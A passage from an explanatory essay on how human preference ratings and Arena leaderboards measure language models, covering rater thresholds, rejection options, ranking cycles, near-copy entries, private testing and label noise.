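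The problem in both cases was what users rewarded, and neither case shows users' thresholds moving. A live test can't remove that problem, because users of both versions may like flattery. If thresholds did drift, a company that compared thumbs ratings from different years would introduce a different error. In the pooled example, both models would get a thumbs up 50% of the time, but in a live test in the second year, the older model would get one 16% of the time and the newer model 50%.

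### Asking whether any answer is good enough

Developers who rely only on paired comparisons avoid many of these problems, but their reward model's scores don't show whether an answer is acceptable. This matters in best-of-N sampling, where a system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. If all of them are bad, it returns the least bad one. In that case, a customer service chatbot might do better to pass the question to a person.

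Rho and Lee propose letting raters reject both answers and treating the rejection as a third option with a reward of 0. If R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two answers,

P(choose A) = exp(R_A) / (1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

An answer is acceptable if its reward is above 0. The quality this requires can differ from question to question, since people may tolerate small errors in a poem but not in a factual answer.

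| R_A | R_B | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 0 | −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the second row, the rater's threshold has risen by 1. Both rewards fall by 1, but the gap between them stays the same, so the reward model can learn the stricter standard without changing its ranking.

The formula assumes IIA, which Rho and Lee accept as an approximation. The approximation is poor for near-identical answers, as in the cases that Xu and colleagues studied. If an answer has a reward of 0, the formula predicts that raters will reject it 50% of the time when they see it alone, but will reject both copies only 33% of the time when they see it next to an identical one. Yet adding a copy gives raters no reason to accept an answer they find unacceptable.

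Rho and Lee tested the idea by having a small language model complete film reviews. Instead of human raters, they used a program that rates how positive a text is, and they added random noise to its choices. On 1,000 test prompts, the reward model wrongly approved 104 unacceptable texts when the language model wrote one completion per prompt. When the language model wrote 32 and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, the number rose to 210, although average quality improved. With more candidates, the reward model is more likely to badly overrate at least one.

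Rho and Lee then had the language model write the completions in batches of 16, stopping early if the best one so far passed a stricter threshold. This reduced wrong approvals from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated raters never changed their standard, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when raters' standards drift. Rho and Lee interpret frequent rejections as a sign that the language model needs improvement, but stricter raters would also cause frequent rejections.

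*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for Arena's "both are bad" votes. It measures real models against an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of 0, so that a model's score reflects its absolute quality. But if voters' standards rise while the votes are collected, that zero mixes old and new standards.

Another approach is to collect a rough quality label for each answer as well as a comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the labels "bad", "normal" and "good", which restrict an answer's score to 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. Both answers in a pair can be labeled "bad" even when one is better than the other.

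Fang and colleagues use two yes/no labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low threshold and a high one. Their reward model predicts both an answer's average quality and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all the choices unchanged. Two thresholds solve this:

spread = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z(share above low) − z(share above high))

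average = low threshold + spread × z(share above low)

Absolute labels fix the scale only while raters' thresholds stay the same. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears them 84% and 50% of the time. Its average and spread are then both 1. If raters become stricter and both thresholds rise by 0.5, the shares fall to 69% and 31%. A developer who still assumes thresholds of 0 and 1 would calculate an average of 0.5 and conclude that the answer was worse.

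The extra labels in the experiments came from other reward models and AI judges. With one training dataset, they raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 71.7% for a standard Bradley–Terry model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. With the same dataset, accuracy on a second benchmark fell from 59.3% to as low as 56.3%. With another dataset, accuracy rose on both benchmarks. Some of the improvement may simply come from the additional judgments, since the standard model learned only from comparisons.

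### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons after each round of training, so raters see increasingly strong answers. If their standards rise over time, the shift cancels out within each pair. But if raters only compare answers from the same round, their choices don't show how much better the new answers are than the old ones. Adding 10 to the score of every new answer would leave the training loss unchanged. A reward model still provides some basis for comparing rounds, because it scores all answers on the same qualities, but there are no human judgments between rounds to check the result against.

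Direct comparisons between old and new answers provide that check. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* simulated how a developer could best use votes to decide whether a new version beats its predecessor. With 1,000 votes between the two versions, the estimated win rate was typically off by 1.5 percentage points. The error rose to 3.0 points when the estimate used the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula and 1,000 votes against unrelated models. Tripling these indirect votes reduced the error only to 2.7 points, because the formula does not account for how sharply voters distinguish similar models.

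The choice of pairs within a round also affects what the reward model learns. Developers sometimes generate many answers and pair the best with the worst or with a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) argues that the quality of the training data depends on which comparisons it contains, not only on how good the winning answers are. If every pair contrasts an excellent answer with a terrible one, the reward model isn't trained on close comparisons, which become more common as the model producing the answers improves.

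A rising standard can keep absolute labels informative as a model improves. If the model's answers improve to an average of 3 while the threshold stays at 0, raters accept 99.9% of them, and the labels barely distinguish better answers from worse ones. If the threshold also rises to 3, raters accept half, and the labels are informative again. But if the threshold keeps rising with the model, the acceptance rate stays the same, so the developer needs another way to measure progress. A standard that becomes more lenient could also create the appearance of progress, as may have happened in the Duke study of research ideas.

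## What an arena ranking measures

An arena vote compares two answers, so a change in the voter's standard affects both and mostly cancels out. But a model earns its score by beating other models, so the score may depend on which models it is compared with.

### When the opponents don't matter

If the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, a model should get the same score whatever opponents it faces. Suppose a model's true score is 1200. It wins 50% of its battles against another model at 1200, which places it level with that opponent, and 91% against a model at 800, which places it 400 points above. Both results give a score of 1200.

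The choice of opponents does affect precision. If the opponent's score is known, the standard error in points is about

174 / √(n × P × (1 − P))

where n is the number of votes and P is the chance of winning. After 1,000 votes, it is 11 points against the equal opponent and 19 against the weaker one. Arena would need about 3,000 votes against the weaker opponent to match 1,000 against the equal one, because a win that everyone expected reveals little.

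LMSYS therefore concentrated early votes on pairs of similar models. It also simulated a rule that picks the pair that would reduce uncertainty most. Random pairing needed 5% more votes than this rule to estimate the scores equally well, and 54% more to estimate the win rate of each pair.

With enough votes, the fitted scores approach the true ones, but *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that this assumes true scores exist.

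### When the opponents change the score

Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of three scores can reproduce this cycle. The table shows the best-fitting scores when voters compare some pairs more often than others, with the average score set at 1000.

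| Share of battles: A–B, B–C, C–A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1049 | 951 | 1000 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1000 | 1049 | 951 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 951 | 1000 | 1049 |

Any of the three models can come first, even though no voter has changed their mind. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that unequal sampling can change a ranking even with unlimited votes.

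Arena corrects for this by giving each vote less weight the more common its pair is. In the second row of the table, an A–B vote would count one-eighth as much as any other, and all three scores would return to 1000. LMSYS described this method in 2024, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an improved version from July 2025. The weights make the scores less precise, so Arena's margins of error widened.

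According to Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, weighting every pair of models equally keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. That is true if the aim is to average over all pairs on the site, but the average still depends on which models are there. If a company adds a near-copy of B, A gains a second opponent it usually beats and C gains a second one it usually loses to. Even with equal weighting, A rises to 1029 and C falls to 971, while B and its copy stay at 1000.

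Real cycles seem to be small. In LMSYS's early data, Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 51% of the time, and GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time. With between 351 and 869 battles per pair, chance could easily explain this. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that formulas allowing for cycles predict new Arena votes hardly any better than the standard formula. But voters distinguish similar models more sharply than the standard formula predicts, so a model's score could depend somewhat on how many similar models are on the site.

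### Entering the same model twice

Entering near-copies of a model can help a company even when the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the lottery ticket effect. Each copy gets its own votes and therefore its own random error, and the company benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 36%.

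A copy also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the company. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect is small when each pair of models receives many votes. With enough models and votes, a company gains from adding a copy of any model that has a real chance of winning a leaderboard the company cares about but is not certain to win it.

To estimate the size of the gain, they treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true scores and used the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate votes. They gave each pair of models as many votes as the average pair had on that leaderboard. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. Gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert questions.

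A jump of seven places can reflect a small change in score. Hays and colleagues note that the first model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. If two copies of a model each have a standard error of 10 points, the higher-scoring one will on average score about 6 points too high. That would raise it two places at the average spacing, and more where models are tightly clustered.

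This effect differs from the vote splitting Xu and colleagues found in longer lists of answers, and from the earlier example in which a copy of B changed the scores of A and C.

| How near-copies affect a ranking | Cause | Do more votes remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote splitting | Similar answers compete in the same list | No |
| Different mix of opponents | Voters' tastes differ, and a copy changes whom the other models face | No |
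| Lottery ticket | Each copy's score has its own random error | Yes |

Hays and colleagues suggest that Arena ask companies to rank their own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its company ranked above it, Arena would lower the higher score to match. A company that submitted two identical copies of a model would have to guess which would score higher by chance, so the second copy would bring almost no advantage. Because a company may not know which of its models is best, the researchers also propose ignoring its ranking wherever the votes clearly separate two models.

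### Testing versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a related practice, in which companies could test several unnamed versions of a model on Arena and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena.

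Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052 on Arena's leaderboard, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. By a rough calculation, two identical models would differ by at least this much about one time in four. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 35.

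The best of many private scores can be high because of luck or because that version is better. Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck but not the difference in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined gain from both. Their paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied.

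Arena estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank to zero as new votes came in. The estimate is plausible, because with 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would typically score about 14 points too high. Near the top of the leaderboard, 11 points could move a model up several places.

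Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

A private test can also mislead buyers if the company releases a different model. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said its leaderboard had listed a version of Llama 4 that Meta customized to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version that people could download.

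### Unequal exposure and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the start-up Reka's models reached at most 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site more useful to visitors.

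With correct weighting, this makes some scores more precise without making them higher. But companies also receive the questions visitors ask their models and can use them for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a small model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a set of Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. Arena objected that an AI judge had chosen the winners, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

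Retired models cause a problem that weighting can't solve. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models included only 47. A retired model keeps its old results, which came from the questions people asked at the time, but those questions change. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

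To show how retiring a model could affect a ranking when the mix of tasks changes, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. Early battles mostly used the first type, and later battles mostly used the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins over D still counted, but the two had no battles in the second half, when most tasks would have favored D. B and C ranked higher than they would have if D had stayed, and A and D ranked lower.

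Weighting corrects for how often two models were compared, but not for when. Arena still uses battles against retired models to calculate current models' scores, because the extra battles make those scores more precise. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena has published a list of retired models since June 2025.

### When a few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that mattered most to the order of the top models. Removing 0.003% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model came first. In a set of 50,000 votes, that would be one or two.

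The researchers deliberately removed the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. The result mainly shows how close the top models were. If a model has 1,000 votes against equal opponents, deleting two of its losses raises its score by only about 0.7 points.

Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. Across the leaderboards they examined, rankings based on AI judges were about as fragile as those based on human judges.

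### Ties and "both are bad"

In a discussion called *Human level representation?*, a visitor to Arena's leaderboard page quoted some of its rating code, which gave each model half a win for a tie or a "both are bad" vote. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI systems that build browser games, scores these votes the same way.

Counting a vote with no winner as half a win for each model pulls their scores together. In the table, A always wins three-quarters of the decisive votes, but the gap between the two scores depends on how many votes have no winner and whether those votes count.

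| Votes in 100 battles | A's share of wins | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 20, no winner 20 | 70% | 147 |
| A 45, B 15, no winner 40 | 65% | 108 |
| Either set, counting only decisive votes | 75% | 191 |

The gap therefore shrinks when "both are bad" votes become more common, as they did in 2024. The ranking also doesn't distinguish a pair that visitors found equally good from a pair they found equally useless. The dataset page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* instead scores a tie as 0.5 and "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. This records that visitors rejected both outputs, but the Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome in which both sides lose.

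Statisticians have extended the formula to include ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes one version, by Rao and Kupper, in which

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

Here a and b are the models' strengths, written as positive numbers, and ν is at least 1. The chance that B wins is b / (b + νa), and the probability left after both models' chances of winning is the chance of a tie. If ν is 1.5, equal models tie 20% of the time, and models with strengths of 3 and 1 tie 15% of the time.

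This fits the idea that closely matched models tie more often, but Tang and colleagues' Arena results did not support that idea. A formula with a single category for ties also can't distinguish "tie" from "both are bad". Frick and colleagues' imaginary bad model, described earlier, is one way to separate them.

### What Arena changed in 2026

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began to count these votes. They come from longer conversations with harder questions. Arena uses only the votes that pick one of the two answers, which excludes ties and "both are bad" votes. As the table above shows, decisive votes alone produce wider gaps, so mixing the two kinds of vote could affect the spacing of the scores.

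Arena found two biases in the new votes. People favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. The second bias may arise because those replies set the voter's expectations, or because a model is better at continuing a conversation that a related model began. Arena estimates each bias and removes it from the scores without needing to know its cause.

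In June, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. It uses signs of success or failure from people's sessions, such as whether they download the resulting files or express disapproval. One of these signals measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In September, Arena changed the calculation to judge every turn it could assess.

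### Choosing one model

A buyer can use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, since a large gap usually means that Arena's visitors prefer one model's answers. Small differences in rank mean much less. In LMArena's example from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth. Arena now calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose margins of error are entirely above its own, and its worst by counting all those that could be above it. By that method, o3 could have ranked anywhere from second to ninth among the ten models listed.

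The overall rank also averages over questions the buyer may never ask. LMSYS had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 questions on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. A buyer who wants film recommendations might choose the cheaper model. Arena's category rankings help with this, although they are based on fewer votes.

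Voters can also miss errors that matter to a buyer. LMSYS asked graduate students to recheck 160 battles using search engines and other sources. Voters agreed with these experts in 73–83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other. LMSYS attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

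Even a perfectly accurate ranking would not show whether the best model is good enough. It also would not show whether someone who uses only one model would notice the difference, because distinction bias can make differences seem larger when people compare options side by side. A buyer could give each shortlisted model the same sample of real work, hide the models' names, and record which results were usable as well as which were better.

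Such a test would be poor at separating close competitors. To measure a 58% win rate to within 8 points, the buyer would need about 150 decisive comparisons. But if one model produced usable work on 45 of 50 tasks and another on 30, the buyer would learn roughly how often each model produces usable work, which is important and can't be read from their ranks.

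## Whether showing raters alternatives on purpose improves the data

A developer could deliberately give raters more to compare. Raters might study some excellent and poor answers before a shift, or see a strong model's answer beside each one they judge. Someone rating the middling tap answer would then know that a good answer starts with the valve. The argument for doing this has four premises:

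1. Raters have a preference that better information would reveal.
2. Alternatives supply that information.
3. The alternatives resemble those that users will face.
4. The improvement survives into the trained model.

If any of them fails, the developer pays for extra reading and may not get a better model.

### Do raters have a preference to reveal?

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to test their view that people often construct preferences on the spot. In one, PRISM, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, on a scale up to 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. In one case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as ratings with no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences that people constructed while rating. For example,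 one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

Showing alternatives would not reveal a hidden preference in either example. A rater would learn nothing from seeing a second greeting. The neutral answer about West may look balanced beside a gushing one and evasive beside a frank one, so the rating could depend on which alternative the developer chose. But the 44 cases don't show how often ratings change this way, because the researchers selected them for their large differences.

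The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points. Both figures seem too high. In their simulation, which drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts (11%) flipped when all five came from the more consistent half of the raters, and another 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. That totals 28 of the 150 requests, so the 18.6% probably combines the two. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

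Good judgment may also look like inconsistency on their measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary within random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues had deliberately varied how harmful the requests were. Someone who gives harmless privacy questions a 10 and dangerous ones a 90 would therefore seem less consistent than someone who gives every privacy question an 80 and every question on another theme a 20.

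A more direct test compared each person's ratings of three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Most judgments were fairly stable, but a substantial minority depended heavily on wording.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone swaps your choice. Fifty crowd workers each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, with a prompt to explain why it was better. The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

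The explanations suggest that many raters still partly remembered their original choice. Wu used AI judges to trace each explanation to one of the two answers.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer the page displayed | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

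Failing to notice a swap does not prove that the original choice was arbitrary. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Asking participants to judge the same pair again would have tested directly whether their preferences were stable, but Wu did not do this. The result gives developers more reason to doubt raters' written explanations than to doubt their choices, since the explanations may not give the real reasons for those choices.

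A rater whose choices vary can still have a usable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer could reasonably train on. If five raters each independently pick A 75% of the time, the majority picks A about 90% of the time. Extra raters don't help if nobody has a preference, or if they all follow the same irrelevant cue, such as which answer comes first.

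*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how stable real choices are. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though the sample is too small to be sure of this difference.

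If someone picks their favored answer with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If we ignore ties and differences between pairs, 68% agreement implies that p is 80%. This is a weak preference, but a model can learn from it. A reward model trained on other participants' strong preferences correctly predicted new ones 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without this training.

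The first premise is therefore most plausible when an answer has a fault the rater would care about, such as leaving out the valve. It is least plausible for greetings and contested questions of tone.

### Do alternatives supply the missing information?

Seeing a second answer can help raters notice a fault. This seems to have happened with the translators in Song and colleagues' study, and it might happen with crowd workers like those in Karpinska and colleagues' study of stories. But a second answer that changes raters' choices doesn't necessarily improve their judgment.

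*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether developers can get people to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants learned a game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short clips of the van's route. The van might earn more points in one clip but make better progress towards its destination in the other. An algorithm that assumes people add up the points in each clip predicts that they will prefer the first, while a regret-based model predicts the second.

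The researchers tried to steer separate groups towards each way of choosing and compared each group with a control group. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly in the intended direction.

| What the researchers did | People in each group | Towards adding up points | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or regret for each clip | 39 for points, 43 for regret, 42 controls | Yes | Yes |
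| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught this in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Of the other two groups, one chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" and the other chose the path that reflected "better decision-making". A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, and tested two questions with ten people in each group. Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction, though one moved people towards a model it wasn't designed for. The statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, so the evidence from these groups of nine or ten people is weaker than the test results make it look.

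Teaching regret may have failed to carry over to the second game because the people taught it were tired. They reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to add up points. There was also less room for improvement, because even the control group's choices in the second game fitted regret better than the choices of people taught to add up points fitted that rule.

These interventions mainly make people's choices fit the algorithm. Everyone had learned the same rules and goal, yet the researchers could push people towards opposite choices about the same two clips. Those opposite choices can't both reflect better judgment of which route is best. They can still be useful, because an algorithm learns more accurately when it interprets an answer the way the person meant it. Chatbot developers face a harder problem, since they don't know a rater's goals in advance. If raters choose differently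 after being trained, developers can't easily tell whether the raters are expressing their own values more clearly or have adopted the developers' values.

Examples of scored answers can likewise change scores without improving judgment. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to mark 55 scripts on a scale from 0 to 100. Each script contained five short physics essays. The models marked first without guidance, then with a marking scheme, and finally with the scheme and five example scripts, ranging from poor to excellent, shown with their human marks. The researchers compared the models' average mark for each script with the average from five human markers.

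| Measure | AI, no guidance | AI, scheme and examples | Human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 52.4 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Standard deviation of marks | 11.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Average error against the human average | 13.42 | 3.16 | – |
| Correlation with the human ranking | 0.09 | 0.03 | – |
| Average correlation between two human markers | – | – | 0.05 |

The examples cut the error by three-quarters but did not help the models rank the scripts. The scheme alone had little effect on the error or the ranking. With the examples, the models seem to have learned where human marks usually fall. A judge that gave every script the average human mark would have an error of about 2.3 points, lower than the models' error with the examples. This figure is a rough calculation from the human markers' spread and agreement.

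The human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays either, so the experiment can't show whether examples help a judge recognize better ones. Because the markers were so unreliable, even a judge who knew each essay's true quality might have a correlation of only about 0.4 with their average. AI models may also use examples differently from people. Still, the result shows why a developer shouldn't treat a smaller error as proof of better judgment.

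### Will users face the same alternatives?

The alternatives raters see may not resemble those users know. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people's preference for personalized answers depended on which model had written both answers.

| Model that wrote both answers | Preferred the other answer | About the same | Preferred the personalized answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 15.4% | 48.1% |
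| GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 21.1% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 9.8% | 30.7% |

A developer would conclude that people dislike personalization from the Gemini pairs alone, but that they like it from the Claude pairs alone. The researchers also used an AI model to select, for each person, the 15 questions whose answers changed most when personal information was added. This selection makes differences easier to study, but the results may not apply to everyday questions, where personalization often changes little.

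How closely the alternatives must match users' experience depends on what the developer wants to learn. An answer that omits the valve is faulty whatever other assistants the user has tried, so a strong alternative that helps raters notice the omission is useful even if no user ever sees that alternative. The match matters more for warmth and length, because how much of them people want may depend on what they are used to. Users also usually see one answer at a time, so the distinction bias that Hsee and Zhang described could lead raters to reward differences that users would never notice.

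Showing raters strong alternatives can also skew their judgments. If every excellent example is long and neatly formatted as well as accurate, raters may start to reward length and formatting. A reference answer shown beside a pair also acts as a third option, and raters could favor whichever answer resembles it in style. Developers can reduce both problems by using strong answers in several styles, including short ones, and adding some polished answers with serious mistakes.

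The best alternatives to show raters also change as users switch to better models. Examples from two years ago may still help raters recognize factual errors, but they would be a poor guide to whether an answer would satisfy people now.

### Does the improvement reach the trained model?

None of these studies showed raters better alternatives, trained a chatbot on their ratings, and then tested whether people liked it more. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that it can be hard to measure how the quality of people's labels affects a model's later performance, and that preferences often have no correct answer to check against.

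In *Influencing Humans*, the researchers learned reward functions from people's choices and tested whether these led the van to play almost perfectly. Judging by the plots, choices from the group they had influenced gave better results than the control group's choices in eight of ten comparisons, and one comparison was mixed. In the other, choices from people trained to add up points gave worse results than untrained people's choices, even though they fitted the algorithm's assumption better. The researchers attribute this to a difficulty in recovering the true rewards from such choices.

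Wu tested the effect of making labels worse. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the 160,800 pairs in a public dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. The table shows how well the smaller model predicted the original labels on separate test pairs.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
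| 50% | 17.4 |

Random labeling errors reduce accuracy only slightly because they usually don't change the order of the answers. If raters prefer A 75% of the time and a developer swaps 20% of the labels, A still wins 65% of the time. But the learned gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62 under the Bradley–Terry formula. In Wu's experiments, the average gap had halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller reward model and 33% for the larger one.

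Suppose that showing raters alternatives cut their random errors from 20% to 10%. By the figures in the table, the reward model's accuracy would rise by only 1.6 points. The learned gaps between answers would also grow, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the alternatives had been a waste of money.

Labeling errors matter much more on close pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, the smaller reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps led to disagreement on only 23%. An alternative is also most likely to change a rater's mind on close pairs, so showing one could improve the data a lot if it draws attention to real faults, or seriously damage the data if it draws attention to style.

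Wu also tested whether bad labels affect the answers a system selects. Each reward model picked the best of up to 64 candidates, and a reward model trained on the original labels judged the result. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers were no better than random ones, as expected, because swapping half the labels at random removes all information about which answer people preferred. Yet even this reward model gave its selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the answers were improving.

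These experiments show that better labels could improve a trained model, but not that showing raters alternatives produces better labels. Wu added errors artificially and did not run the full reinforcement learning process. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight improves a reward model.

### What each design fixes

Worked examples and reference answers are meant to change how people judge. Other designs make errors easier to detect or average out without changing how raters judge.

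| Design | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples before rating | Raters use the same scale differently | Raters can't tell which of two answers is better |
| Fixed reference answers | Raters lack the knowledge to spot a fault | The reference is wrong or too narrow |
| A forced choice plus an acceptability verdict | A change in threshold looks like a change in preference | Nobody knows why an answer became unacceptable |
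| Random order | One answer always benefits from its position | Each rater still sees the answers in some order |
| Repeated items | The developer can't tell stable judgments from unstable ones | A rater is consistently wrong |

Worked examples are already common. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters first scored the same ten answers separately, then discussed any scores that differed by two points or more on a scale from 0 to 3. Discussing their reasons could improve discrimination as well as calibration, but it could also lead them to agree on a mistake. Li and colleagues gave their raters only two examples, a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. These fix the ends of the scale but give little guidance on borderline requests, which made up most of the set.

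Some developers test raters instead of teaching them. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between AI-generated images, accepted only people who agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, but someone who agreed with the artists on 80% of all pairs would fail more than a third of the time. Such a test can keep out careless raters, but it can also exclude people whose taste differs from the artists', even if ordinary users share their taste.

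Fixed reference answers work best when a question has a clear right answer. Yeadon and colleagues also had AI models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Giving the models a correct solution cut their average error from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks and raised the correlation with human marks from 0.85 to 0.89. A deliberately false solution increased the error to 31.6% and lowered the correlation to 0.77. The human markers had the correct solution too, so some of the improvement may reflect shared guidance. Even with an official solution, all five models rejected some correct answers that used different wording or rounding. Developers should therefore check references carefully and tell raters that other good answers exist.

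Developers can also mix a reference answer into the queue as an ordinary item, where raters don't use it as a guide. Changes in its scores then help developers correct for drift, as with frozen models on Arena.

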